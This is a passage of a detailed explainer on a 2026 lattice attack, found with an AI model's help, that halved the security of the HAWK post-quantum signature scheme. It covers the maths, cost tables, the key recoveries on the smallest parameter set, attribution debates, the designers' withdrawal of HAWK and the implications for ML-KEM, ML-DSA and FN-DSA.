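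Straznickas and Weis rewrote both conditions as linear equations, like the one for the toy key. The first condition alone leaves a lattice of 1,024 dimensions, which is no smaller than HAWK's own, but adding the second reduces it to 512 dimensions.

The second condition combines the flip with complex conjugation, the symmetry that earlier attacks had relied on. Saarinen describes the attack as a combination of two well-known symmetries. With conjugation alone, the same construction leaves a lattice of dimension 768. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reached a lattice of the same shape through quaternions two days after Anthropic's announcement, and it leads to their weaker result of SVP in dimension 385. They found it striking that all three attacks that summer led to lattices of such similar shape, and suspected hidden connections between them.

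Two properties of the 512-dimensional lattice help the attacker. First, the secret table is always one of the lattice's shortest vectors, whatever f and g the owner drew, so no key is safer than another. Second, the lattice is almost a plain grid. After rescaling, its points lie 1 unit apart along 257 perpendicular directions and √2 units apart along the other 255.

This shape matters because Ducas's theorem, which roughly halves the dimension in which an attacker has to solve SVP, covered only the plain grid. Ducas's algorithm works in rounds, and the proof requires each round to make a certain amount of progress. A round can fall short of that when some directions are stretched. Straznickas and Weis kept the algorithm and replaced that part of the proof, building on work by Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen. Each round has two halves, and they showed that when one stalls on the stretched grid,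 the other makes up for it.

The algorithm then returns all the shortest vectors. HAWK-512 has 514, but only two, the secret table and its negative, lead to the key. The odd-even pattern distinguishes them from the rest.

From there the attack follows van Gent and Pulles. The flip leaves half of the hidden grid in place, which is the worst case in their analysis. They had estimated a block size of 257 for this case. Straznickas and Weis worked out that the part left in place is exactly a plain grid of 512 dimensions, so Ducas's original theorem applies and proves the estimate. Finding the automorphism and using it therefore require solving SVP in the same dimension.

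The full theorem shows that, for every n that is a power of two and at least 4, a deterministic algorithm can compute a working secret key from any HAWK-n public key. The algorithm takes a polynomial number of ordinary steps and needs a polynomial number of exact solutions to SVP in dimension at most n/2 + 1. The attacker needs no signatures and no access to the owner's device. The proof assumes nothing unproven, whereas the June attack by Nelson and colleagues depended on four heuristics, one of which failed.

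### Why the attack is still exponential

The theorem moves the problem into fewer dimensions, but the attacker still has to solve SVP there. A common rule of thumb, called Core-SVP, estimates that solving SVP once in dimension β takes 2^(0.292β) steps. This gives 2^75 steps for HAWK-512, where β is 257, and 2^150 for HAWK-1024, where β is 513. Doubling n still doubles the exponent, as it did before the attack, but the exponent is now smaller for each n. By contrast, a polynomial-time attack whose running time grew as n³ would take only eight times as many steps when n doubled.

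Straznickas and Weis tried to halve the dimension once more by the same method and found that the algorithm gets stuck before it finishes. They leave open whether another method could go below n/2.

### What the attack costs

Straznickas and Weis prove the dimension in which the attacker has to solve SVP and a limit on how many times. They estimate the work per solution with the same model HAWK's designers used, a count of logic gates that Martin Albrecht and three colleagues published in 2020. In that model, one solution in 257 dimensions takes about 2^86 gates, compared with 2^141 at the designers' block size. The attack on HAWK-512 needs at most about four million solutions (2^21.9), which brings the total to 2^108 gates.

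These estimates assume that the fastest known SVP methods perform as well in high dimensions as experiments and heuristic analysis suggest. Using only methods with a proven running time, the attack on HAWK-512 takes around 2^257 steps, far more than the designers' estimate for the old attack. Nobody sets parameters that way, because it would make nearly every lattice scheme look much stronger than it is.

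In the table, each arrow leads from the figure for the old attack to the figure for the new one.

| | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block size, or proven SVP dimension | 211 → 129 | 452 → 257 | 940 → 513 |
| Solving SVP once, by Core-SVP | 2^62 → 2^38 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^274 → 2^150 |
| Solving SVP once, in gates | 2^74 → 2^52 | 2^141 → 2^86 | 2^278 → 2^158 |
| Whole attack, in gates, with the proven limit | not given | 2^150 → 2^108 | 2^288 → 2^182 |
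| Whole attack, in gates, heuristic estimate | not given | 2^150 → 2^80.8 | 2^288 → 2^146.5 |
| NIST's yardstick | none | 2^143 | 2^272 |

The heuristic estimates are lower because they assume smaller block sizes and fewer SVP solutions. Lattice reduction usually finds a very short vector sooner than anyone can prove it will, and the stretched directions make this lattice sparser than a plain grid, so its shortest vectors are easier to find. The standard formula predicts success at block size 205 for HAWK-512 and 432 for HAWK-1024, compared with the proven 257 and 513. Straznickas and Weis also counted only one pass of BKZ at that block size, as the designers had done for the old attack, so their estimate uses 512 SVP solutions instead of the four million.

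They put the formula's uncertainty at about ten in the block size, or 2.4 bits in the computation required, based on a comparison with the designers' simulations of the original HAWK lattice. Nobody had yet run such a simulation for the new lattice, so the heuristic figures are a little less certain than the designers'.

### What "halved" means

Anthropic announced that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half and reduced its "effective keysize" by a factor of two. This is right for the proven SVP dimension, since Ducas's theorem gave 513 for HAWK-512 before July and the new theorem gives 257.

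The block sizes in the table fall by less than half: 39% for HAWK-256, 43% for HAWK-512 and 45% for HAWK-1024. The table compares a heuristic estimate for the old attack with a proven bound for the new one, which makes the drop look smaller. As n grows, the old block size approaches n and the new dimension stays at n/2 + 1, so the ratio of new to old approaches one half. If heuristic estimates are used for both attacks, the new block size is already less than half the old one for all three parameter sets.

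With the proven limit on SVP solutions, the exponent of the total work falls from 150 to 108 for HAWK-512 (28%) and from 288 to 182 for HAWK-1024 (37%). The exponents fall by less than half for two main reasons. The new totals again use the proven dimension instead of the smaller heuristic block size, which adds about 14 bits for HAWK-512 and 21 for HAWK-1024. They also include the most SVP solutions the proof allows, while the old totals include only one pass of BKZ, the least an attacker could need. This difference adds another 13 or 14 bits. The heuristic estimates treat both attacks the same way, and their exponents fall by 46% and 49%. It is therefore fair to say that the attack halved HAWK's bits of security if one trusts the heuristics, as the designers did when they chose their parameters.

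Halving the exponent weakens a scheme far more than halving the work needed to attack it. Even the cautious estimate, a drop from 2^150 to 2^108, cuts the work by a factor of about four trillion. The heuristic estimate cuts it by a factor of nearly 700 billion billion.

### Where this leaves the security categories

Bos and colleagues had given HAWK-512 a margin of seven bits over category 1. At 2^108, HAWK-512 falls 35 bits short, so an attack would take about 34 billion times less computation than the category requires. At 2^80.8, it falls 62 bits short. Category 1 is NIST's lowest, so HAWK-512 no longer qualifies for any category.

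HAWK-1024 misses category 5, its target, by 90 bits even with the proven limit, and it also misses the category 3 threshold of 2^207. It still clears category 1, by 39 bits with the proven limit but by only 3.5 bits on the heuristic estimate, a margin not much larger than the estimate's uncertainty.

The attack makes it easier to recover the key, but not to forge a signature without it. A scheme is only as strong as the easiest attack on it, and someone who recovers the key can sign anything.

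### What the cost models leave out

Both the old and the new totals count only the work of solving SVP. They leave out the polynomial-time arithmetic around it, which is small by comparison. They also leave out the work of reading and writing memory, some overheads inside the SVP methods, and an overhead of roughly 2^5 for building up to the full block size in stages. Real attacks would therefore take more work than the table shows, both before and after July.

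These omissions probably do not exaggerate the damage to HAWK. The fastest SVP methods need memory that grows exponentially with the dimension, so including it would raise the estimate for the old attack, in 452 dimensions, more than for the new one, in 257, and widen the gap between them. An absolute figure such as 2^80.8 is less reliable than the gap, and it does not mean that somebody with enough money could break HAWK-512 today.

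The published figures for HAWK-256 differ slightly. Anthropic's post says that the attack reduced the expected cost of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The paper gives a reduction from 2^62 to 2^38, a factor of about 17 million. The 2^64 is probably the designers' rough estimate, while Straznickas and Weis got 2^62 by converting the designers' block size. The paper's figures are for solving SVP once, but the post presents its figures as the cost of the full attack. Measured in gates, the cost of solving SVP once falls from 2^74 to 2^52, a factor of about four million.

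### Breaking HAWK-256

Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys, which they generated with the designers' reference software. Every attempt recovered a working secret key. Two separate runs on one of the public keys produced different secret keys, as expected, because any key that fits the public table will sign. Both secret keys passed the reference software's test of signing a message and checking the signature.

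Each recovery took a few hours on a single server with 96 processor cores. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) gives the time as about 3 hours and 42 minutes. Searching for shortest vectors of the new lattice took nearly all of that time.

The program used ordinary heuristic lattice reduction instead of the provable method, and it took two shortcuts near the end, one of which has no proven running time. The demonstration therefore does not test the proof's limit of millions of SVP solutions. It does show that the new lattice has the expected short vectors, that they lead to the key, and that a real attacker would need much less computation than the proof allows. The program needed only one large search, in somewhat fewer than the 129 dimensions in the proof.

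Anthropic's 2^38 is a Core-SVP figure. Core-SVP leaves out so much overhead that it is useful for comparing attacks but poor at predicting how long one will take. At a billion steps a second, one core would finish 2^38 steps in less than five minutes. The actual run used about 355 core-hours, or about 2^50 steps at the same speed. The demonstration confirmed that HAWK-256 is practical to break, but it did not show that the attack takes only 2^38 steps.

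HAWK-256 was only a practice target, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. Their timings on smaller keys they created for testing show how quickly the difficulty grows. On a single core, the program took 1.4 seconds at n = 32, 19 seconds at n = 64 and 8.6 minutes at n = 128, so the time grew by a factor of about 14 and then about 27. The next doubling, to HAWK-256, multiplied the computing time by about 2,500, although the program used a different search method for HAWK-256.

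Under the heuristic cost model, breaking HAWK-512 would take about 2^30, or one billion, times as much work as breaking HAWK-256. If that is roughly right, the server that broke HAWK-256 in an afternoon would need on the order of half a million years to break HAWK-512, even if it had enough memory.

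## How was the attack found and checked, and how much of it was new?

Almost all public information about the discovery comes from Anthropic. The company says one of its researchers had Claude Mythos Preview work on HAWK, and that the model found the attack within about a week with very little technical help. Outsiders can check the resulting proof and code, but not Anthropic's account of how they were produced.

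### Sixty hours with several agents

Anthropic ran the model as a team of agents that worked independently and exchanged messages. The agents had an isolated computing environment, Python, the mathematics software Sage and access to published cryptography papers. They first surveyed the literature at length, then worked on ideas through mathematical reasoning and computer experiments. Once they had an attack, they wrote a program that ran it from start to finish so the operator could see it work.

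The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes their contribution as project management, such as advice on how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use to check them.

Two agents produced the key idea together. Both started looking into it, and one soon rejected it as infeasible, but the other kept going and found a way to make it work. They continued exchanging messages until both agreed they had an effective attack. Anthropic does not explain what had looked infeasible. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, an article on the website PostQuantum.com, comments that human research groups lose promising ideas to this kind of early rejection all the time.

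Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours in total, and the model usage cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access. The cost excludes the operator's salary and the weeks people later spent checking the attack and writing it up.

Anthropic is the only source for the hours, the cost, the operator's background, the small amount of guidance and the exchange between the two agents. It released a paper and code for the HAWK attack, but not the prompts or the model's reasoning. For an attack on the cipher AES that it published the same day, it released the researcher's prompts and the model's reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. Most outsiders could not repeat the HAWK experiment because Mythos Preview was not on general release.

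Anthropic's descriptions also differ slightly in emphasis. According to Qtonic Quantum, the announcement on NIST's mailing list credited the model with finding the attack "with minimal technical guidance from people". In the paper, Straznickas and Weis write more cautiously that most of the mathematical discoveries were "AI-assisted" and that the human authors mainly directed, organized and verified the work. Saarinen, who needed a few hundred prompts to test the Guessing Game attack, complained in August that OpenAI and Anthropic try to make research sound as if it takes a single prompt. Anthropic has not said how many prompts the HAWK work took.

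Hengyi Luo's weaker attack makes the account more plausible. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) names Luo as the researcher who told the mailing list that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced an attack on HAWK with minimal human guidance. If so, models from two companies produced successful attacks on HAWK in the same summer. But Luo had already co-discovered HAWK's quarter-turn symmetry, so his case isn't evidence that someone without a background in lattices could have obtained the attack.

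### From June to 28 July

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before it told the public. It also asked academics whether its findings were valid, and gave advance copies to partners in the US government and industry. The designers therefore already knew about this attack on 5 July, when Saarinen published the analysis of the Guessing Game that removed one apparent threat to HAWK. Anthropic's attack also predates Luo's draft of 17 July, although the public learned of both at about the same time.

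Weis announced the attack on NIST's mailing list on Tuesday 28 July, the day Anthropic published its post and the paper. (The news aggregator fast-feed, summarizing an Ars Technica story, dates the announcement to Monday and the withdrawal to Tuesday, both a day too early.) Daniel Apon replied on the list that the result checked out independently. Qtonic Quantum says this reply came about five hours after the announcement, while *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* says only "within hours". The Hacker News (2026) reported that the thread had no replies, presumably because its reporter looked before Apon wrote.

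Apon is director of cryptography at Anduril Industries and a former NIST cryptographer, and had recently helped to refute two other claims. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports that in May Apon confirmed a fatal flaw in the paper it describes. In June, Nelson and colleagues credited Apon and one other person when they corrected the Guessing Game. That record gives Apon's quick confirmation some weight. But five hours is enough either to run Anthropic's program once or to read through the main proof, and neither account of the thread explains which Apon did.

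The designers' own check carries more weight because they had weeks for it, knew the scheme better than anyone, and had every reason to look for a mistake. Straznickas and Weis thank Thomas Pornin and the rest of the HAWK team for reviewing the work. That team includes Ducas and Pulles, who wrote or co-wrote two of the results the proof depends on. When the designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, they confirmed the attack's main effect.

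### A recovered key either signs or it does not

A sceptic can check the attack on HAWK-256 without knowing anything about lattices. They generate a new key pair, give Anthropic's program only the public key, and wait a few hours. The program then signs a message with the key it has recovered, and the designers' reference software checks the signature. The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), calls verification in such cases "extremely easy".

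The Hacker News explains that the owner's secret key is a 96-byte seed, from which the software derives everything else. The program produces a 592-byte key rather than this seed, and signatures made with that key are just as valid.

This test covers only HAWK-256. The program rejects all other keys, and nobody has the computing power to run the attack on HAWK-512, so the claims about the two larger sizes depend on the proof and the cost model. To help readers check the proof, Straznickas and Weis supply a script that tests the proof's statements about the second lattice on random small keys, with n up to 32. For keys this small, the script can list all the shortest vectors and confirm that there are as many as the proof predicts. When The Hacker News reported on the attack in late July, it had not found anyone outside Anthropic who had reproduced the HAWK-256 recovery.

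The attack on AES was much harder to check. It applies to a weakened version of AES-128 that scrambles the data in seven rounds instead of ten, and it improves on an attack from 2013. Mythos found a way to skip a step in which the attacker tries 256 possible values, and Anthropic estimates that this makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker must first obtain the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen messages under a single key, so nobody can run it. Anthropic's code recovers complete keys only for a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For the full-size cipher, it times parts of the attack, as The Hacker News describes, and the researchers extrapolate from those timings. The model took about a week to develop the attack, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The size of the improvement depends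 on how it is measured. The new attack needs no fewer messages than the old one, and *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* notes that a variant that balances messages against computation beats the 2013 attack by only 2.7 bits.

### The missing step

The 2025 theorem of Daan van Gent and Pulles left open how to find a nontrivial automorphism. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that, in hindsight, only one modest step was missing, which AI assistance has now supplied.

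Most of the other parts already existed. The flip from X to −X is a standard symmetry of HAWK's number field, and the attack's other main tools come from Ducas and from van Gent and Pulles. In 2025, Chevignard and colleagues used the public key to build a lattice in which the secret is a shortest vector. But for HAWK-512 that lattice has 1,024 dimensions, the same number as HAWK's own lattice, so it did not help an attacker.

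The new part was a way to write down a smaller lattice that contains the flip. The table the attacker is looking for must turn into its inverse when flipped. Only linear conditions produce a lattice, and conditions that involve an inverse are usually not linear. But if a two-by-two table has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and ad − bc = 1, its inverse has rows (d, −b) and (−c, a). These are the same four entries, rearranged and with two signs changed, so the condition is linear. Straznickas and Weis also had to extend Ducas's proof to the new lattice.

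None of this is advanced by the field's standards. Saarinen told the August workshop that the HAWK team knew most of the ingredients well. Green similarly wrote on Cryptography Engineering that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, and that its strength is in applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. In support, he quotes Claude, which called the result "a little embarrassing for the field" because none of its ingredients were exotic. Green warns that specialists may see it differently.

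The step is easier to call modest now than it was before July. Van Gent and Pulles had publicly described what to look for but doubted that anyone could feasibly find it, and more than a year later nobody had published the missing step.

One probable reason is that researchers were looking for a complete break. Their methods relied on complex conjugation, which was the natural place to look because Gentry and Szydlo's polynomial-time algorithm works for that symmetry. Straznickas and Weis point out that Gentry and Szydlo had already limited themselves to it in 2002, when they suggested how to extend their algorithm. The flip gives only a faster exponential attack, but that was enough against a scheme with seven bits to spare.

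### Who was the human who got there the same week?

Ducas also thinks the attack drew on ideas that van Gent and others had been pursuing. Ducas told Leiden University that the last step tends to be easier than finding the right direction, because by then people can see where they are heading. Ducas added that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. According to the article, a human reached similar results later that week, which would suggest people were about to find the weakness anyway.

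The article does not name this person. The most likely match is Mureau or Pellet-Mary, who wrote a paper together dated 30 July. Apart from Luo's attack, which GPT-5.6 reportedly produced, theirs is the only other one known from that week. They had tested part of their method in software. It worked on every key they tried at n = 64 and on some at n = 128, where they ran short of computing power.

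If Ducas did mean this paper, "similar" overstates the resemblance. For HAWK-512, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack solves SVP in dimension 385, against 257 for Anthropic's, so by the Core-SVP rule of thumb each solution takes more than 100 billion times as much work. But part of their method extends to other rank-2 lattices over the same number fields, while Anthropic's attack is specific to HAWK's grid. Their paper is good evidence that people would soon have weakened HAWK without Anthropic's help, but it does not show that they were about to halve its security.

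### Credit, and the comparison with top experts

The paper lists two human authors and describes the model's part in its acknowledgements. Straznickas and Weis also thank the HAWK team there, especially for feedback on "proper attribution for some of our attack's components", and add that AI-assisted work makes attribution more difficult. They don't explain why, but a model trained on a large literature can use an idea without indicating where it came from, and an operator from outside the field may not recognize it. Green lists who should get credit for such results as one of the questions still open.

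Anthropic concludes from its two attacks that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Everyone quoted here has some stake in whether that is true. Anthropic sells the model, Ducas co-designed HAWK, which the model weakened, and van Gent co-wrote the theorem that suggested the approach.

Cong Ling had been trying to do the same thing. On 30 July, Ling wrote to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis," in a post that Saarinen reproduces. Ling concluded that AI had outpaced the group twice, with its dimension-halving algorithm and with the Guessing Game.

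For the narrow task of finding a better attack on HAWK, Anthropic's claim holds up. Some of the best lattice cryptographers had worked on HAWK's keys for years, and the model found a stronger attack than any of them had published. But the 60-hour figure exaggerates the contrast. Several agents worked in parallel for that time, and nobody knows how many hours experts had spent on the specific question that van Gent and Pulles left open, which may not have been many.

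The claim is weaker if it covers cryptographic research as a whole, because people chose HAWK as the target and a published theorem already described what an attacker would need. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the model picked that theorem out of the literature without a specialist's advice, when several other lines of attack were available. This is part of what Ducas means by finding a direction, but it is a good deal less than proposing the theorem. Ducas also argues that mathematics needs people to keep classifying, unifying and comparing results, and that AI does not yet do this diligently. The trouble over attribution is consistent with that, since HAWK's designers had to help work out whose results the model had combined.

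## Why did the designers withdraw HAWK instead of repairing it?

HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, about 17 hours after Anthropic posted to NIST's mailing list, by Qtonic Quantum's count. Bos and colleagues explain why in a short notice on the Hawk website. They confirm that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover a working secret key, and say that "naive" workarounds, such as doubling the parameters or moving to modules of higher rank, would make HAWK "uncompetitive compared to other (standardized) lattice candidates".

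HAWK was meant to be smaller and faster than the lattice schemes NIST already had. The designers argue in their withdrawal notice that the obvious repairs would remove that advantage, though they do not call HAWK irreparable.

The team had known about the attack since June, so it had at least four weeks, not 17 hours, to check the mathematics and consider repairs. Nobody has said when it decided to withdraw HAWK. Earlier on 29 July, The Hacker News found no public indication of whether the designers would change HAWK's parameters or security claims.

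### Doubling the parameters

The simplest repair would have been to drop HAWK-512 and offer HAWK-1024, which the team had already specified, for category 1 instead of category 5.

HAWK-1024 still qualifies for category 1 after the attack, but the heuristic estimate of 2^146.5 gates puts it only 3.5 bits above the threshold, half the margin that HAWK-512 had before July. An improvement to the attack that lowered the block size from 432 to about 417 would remove that margin, by the conversion Straznickas and Weis use. HAWK has no size between HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 because n must be a power of two.

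The table compares the sizes in bytes, taken from the specifications of the three schemes. The numbers after ML-DSA denote its parameter sets.

| | Public key | Signature | Together | Security category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 | 1 before the attack, none after |
| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,563 | 1 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2,440 | 1,221 | 3,661 | 5 before the attack, about 1 after |
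| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 | 2 |
| Falcon-1024 | 1,793 | 1,280 | 3,073 | 5 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 7,219 | 5 |

Before the attack, HAWK-512's public key and signature together were within 16 bytes of Falcon-512's and less than half the size of ML-DSA-44's, and HAWK didn't need Falcon's floating-point arithmetic. After the attack, a user who wanted category 1 security would need HAWK-1024, whose public key and signature total 3,661 bytes. That is about 2.3 times the size of Falcon-512's and nearly the same as ML-DSA-44's, which is already a standard and is designed for a slightly higher security category.

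The total size matters less for some uses. A device that checks firmware updates can store the public key permanently, so each update only needs to include the signature. HAWK-1024 would still save space there, because its signature is about half as long as ML-DSA-44's. But Falcon-512's signature is only about half as long as HAWK-1024's. Someone who most wants short signatures would choose Falcon, and someone who wants a simple implementation could use ML-DSA, which also avoids floating-point arithmetic.

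HAWK-1024 would have kept part of HAWK's speed advantage over Falcon. In Bos and colleagues' published timings, it takes about 2.1 times as long as HAWK-512 to sign and twice as long to verify on a desktop processor. Generating a key takes about five times as long. HAWK-512 signed nearly four times as fast as Falcon-512 in the designers' 2022 comparison, so HAWK-1024 would probably still sign faster than Falcon-512, though by less than a factor of two.

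The loss would have been greater on small chips. Bos and colleagues had recommended HAWK for cheap embedded processors, including an Infineon family with 16 kibibytes of memory (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes). HAWK-512 can generate keys, sign and verify within 14 kibibytes. HAWK-1024 needs 27 kibibytes to generate a key, so the manufacturer would have to generate it elsewhere and load it onto the chip, which could then sign and verify in 11 kibibytes.

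Doubling would also have left HAWK without a parameter set for category 5, since HAWK-1024 would no longer qualify. The designers never specified a HAWK-2048, but the attack's theorem covers that size and gives an SVP dimension of 1,025, above the block size of 940 used for HAWK-1024's original security claim. If HAWK-2048's public key and signature were each twice the size of HAWK-1024's, they would total about 7,300 bytes, slightly more than for ML-DSA-87 and well over twice as much as for Falcon-1024. The total would probably be higher, because the public key grew by a factor of 2.4 and the signature by 2.2 between HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024.

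Anthropic had reached the same conclusion in its announcement, writing that doubling the keys removes many of the reasons for choosing HAWK. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green likewise considers doubling the keys a fix in theory, but says it makes the scheme's existence much harder to justify because efficiency was its whole motivation.

Qtonic Quantum argues that HAWK was already marginal before the attack. It cites a mailing-list remark that HAWK-1024's key and signature together are about as large as ML-DSA-44's. The sizes are right, but before July this compared a scheme meant for category 5 with one meant for category 2. HAWK-1024 was about half the size of ML-DSA-87, its proper counterpart. Falcon-1024 was smaller than both, so HAWK's case at that level always depended on speed and ease of implementation. The comparison with ML-DSA-44 became damaging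 only after the attack reduced HAWK-1024's security to about the same level.

### Why larger secrets would not have helped

A repair with less overhead would have been to keep n at 512 and draw the secret polynomials f and g from a wider range. The designers had used a similar defense against the old attack by making key generation reject pairs that were too short.

Larger coefficients would make the public key longer but would not stop the new attack, because the table that the attacker looks for is equally short for every key. For the same reason, adding another test to key generation could not have saved HAWK-512, since there are no strong keys for it to select.

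### Moving to higher rank

The designers name higher rank as a possible way around the attack, and the attack's construction suggests why. It needs a condition on the inverse of a table to be linear, as it is for HAWK's two-by-two tables. At rank 3, each of HAWK's basis vectors would consist of three polynomials instead of two, and the tables would be three-by-three. Each entry of the inverse would then be a difference of two products, so the condition would no longer be linear and its solutions would no longer form a lattice. That stops this particular construction but does not prove that rank 3 is secure.

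The drawback of moving to rank 3 is easiest to see in the public key, which is a table of inner products. At rank 2 the table has three different entries, and the owner publishes only two because anyone can calculate the third from them. At rank 3 it has six, of which one can again be calculated, so the owner has to publish five. With polynomials of the same length, the public key would grow to well over twice its size. Shorter polynomials would offset some of that growth, but the team gave no figures in its notice and said only that the result would be uncompetitive.

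### Changing the number field

The notice does not mention changing the rule for multiplying polynomials, but Straznickas and Weis discuss which rules their attack covers. The attack needs a symmetry, other than complex conjugation, that undoes itself when applied twice. HAWK's rule always provides one, but some other rules do not.

The smallest case their theorem covers is n = 4, where X^4 = −1 and so X^8 = 1. The symmetries replace X with X^k for k = 1, 3, 5 or 7. Applying any of them twice gives back X, because it replaces X with X^(k×k), and the squares 1, 9, 25 and 49 are each one more than a multiple of 8. The case k = 1 changes nothing, and k = 7 is complex conjugation. The case k = 5 is the flip that the attack uses, because X^5 = −X.

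Now suppose that the rule makes X^5 = 1 instead, for an X other than 1. Then k can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, with squares 1, 4, 9 and 16. Apart from k = 1, only k = 4 gives a square one more than a multiple of 5, and this is complex conjugation again, so there is no flip to exploit. Straznickas and Weis prove that the same holds whenever the exponent that gives 1 is a power of an odd prime, or twice such a power. Apart from a few trivial cases, every other exponent has a suitable symmetry. They have proved the full attack only for powers of two, but they expect from early computations on small examples that it works for many of the rest.

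Fields without a flip are still partly vulnerable, because an attacker can run the construction with complex conjugation alone. This gives a lattice with three quarters as many dimensions as the original. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the block size then falls to about 0.72 of its previous value, with results from 0.69 to 0.73 depending on the field. With the flip, the same heuristic gives 0.42 to 0.46 for HAWK's three parameter sets.

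The weaker variant would still matter to a scheme with a security margin as small as HAWK-512's seven bits. Multiplying a block size of 452 by 0.72 reduces it to about 325, which removes 37 bits of security by the Core-SVP rule of thumb.

Changing the field would also disrupt the structure that made HAWK fast. Under HAWK's rule, the powers of X are perpendicular and equal in length, so the lattice is a plain grid and the signer can draw each coordinate separately. Straznickas and Weis point out that the powers of X are not perpendicular in the fields that escape the flip. They list these fields to show how far the attack reaches and do not propose any of them for a new version of HAWK.

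### Sixteen days before the deadline

On 18 May, four days after announcing the third round, NIST posted *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) on its mailing list. Teams had until 14 August to submit updated specifications and code, with a short document describing their changes. HAWK's designers withdrew 16 days before the deadline, but they had received the attack in June, six to eleven weeks before updates were due.

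The guidelines also limited what an update could contain. NIST expected changes to be relatively minor unless its May report had asked for them. It warned that significant changes might show that a scheme was "not mature enough for standardization", and said it would check whether any change required a major re-evaluation. For HAWK, the report had encouraged more analysis of the security assumptions.

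Offering HAWK-1024 for category 1 would have fitted these limits easily, since the parameters and code already existed, but its overhead was already clear from published tables. Moving to rank 3 or to another field would have required new key-generation and signing algorithms, new security proofs and new experiments to set the parameters. Even if a team could finish this work by mid-August, NIST would have had good reason to treat the result as a new scheme. Teams that expected trouble meeting the deadline could contact NIST in advance, but even with more time, a redesign would not have counted as a minor change.

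The designers' notice does not mention the deadline, but the deadline may help explain why they did not keep HAWK in the competition while they looked for a cleverer repair. The word "naive" in their notice leaves room for such a repair, but they would have had only a few weeks to find it and convince themselves that it was secure.

### What withdrawal means

HAWK's designers chose to withdraw the scheme themselves, and NIST did not disqualify it. NIST wrote on its candidate page that "the submission team has withdrawn HAWK", and The Hacker News reports that NIST added this note after the team's announcement.

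Having been withdrawn, HAWK can no longer become a standard through this competition. By October 2026, the candidate page linked to specifications and code packages for the other eight schemes, but only to the team's website for HAWK.

HAWK's specification and code are still public, and the withdrawal does not retract the research or forbid anyone to use the scheme. The designers have changed their website, which now says HAWK "was intended to be secure" against classical and quantum computers and describes the security levels of HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 as those it "initially" targeted.

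### "One step too far"

Léo Ducas told Leiden University that the attack showed this particular design to be less secure than the team had hoped, but did not break HAWK completely, unlike the attack on SIKE, an earlier candidate that was broken on a laptop in an hour. People can still use HAWK securely, but only in a form too inefficient to compete. The university's article says that the team had deliberately pushed for the greatest possible efficiency and knew that this was risky. "We went one step too far in comparison with the now standardised methods," Ducas said.

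Ducas did not say which step that was, but the specification describes several that the team took for efficiency. HAWK grew out of a more general framework published by Ducas and Wessel van Woerden, which used the lattice isomorphism problem without polynomial structure. To make it practical, the designers added that structure, which made the keys far smaller. They also drew signatures from a narrower distribution, which made the signatures shorter but meant that the framework's original security proof no longer applied. HAWK therefore needed omSVP, the newer assumption that the designers later had to amend.

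The July attack depends on the first of these steps, because the flip from X to −X exists only because HAWK's keys consist of polynomials. The designers could not simply undo that step, since an unstructured public key would be far too large. They would have to find another structure that saves nearly as much space but gives an attacker less to exploit.

Ducas expects research on the idea to continue. He told the university that without the pressure of standardization, "we can take the time to understand these ideas properly".

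## What does the attack mean for the lattice schemes that remain?

HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine third-round candidates in NIST's additional-signatures process, so its withdrawal leaves none. The lattice schemes that remain come from NIST's earlier competition: ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA and FN-DSA for signatures.

The July attack does not work against any of the three. It needs a public key like HAWK's, which is a table of inner products for a secret basis of a publicly known lattice. Four months later, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is far too slow to break either scheme, but it weakens the argument that HAWK's trouble was unique to HAWK.

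### Two finished standards and a late one

ML-KEM and ML-DSA have been US federal standards since August 2024. FN-DSA, the standard version of Falcon, is not finished. Perlner told a NIST conference in September 2025 that the first public draft was "basically written, awaiting approval" (*FIPS 206 Status Update*). In August 2026, the software company wolfSSL reported that NIST had still not published it (*wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*).

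The final standard had not appeared by the end of November either. NIST's *Post-quantum cryptography* page, which announces a report from October 2026, lists only three released standards, and the third, SLH-DSA, does not use lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), dated 30 November, names only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current structured-lattice standards. It comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts.

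The wait for the FN-DSA standard could go on for some time. NIST took about a year to finalize the drafts of its first three standards, and Mattsson (2025) asked it on the mailing list to allow longer for FN-DSA and to consider several drafts. Some users have adopted Falcon without waiting for the standard. The blockchain Algorand has let account holders sign with Falcon-1024 since August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Algorand’s 2027 Quantum Goal Extends Beyond Account Signatures* (2026). NIST plans some changes, unrelated to HAWK, to the submitted version of Falcon, so early users may have to update their software when the standard comes out.

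### Equations with errors, and a hidden ratio

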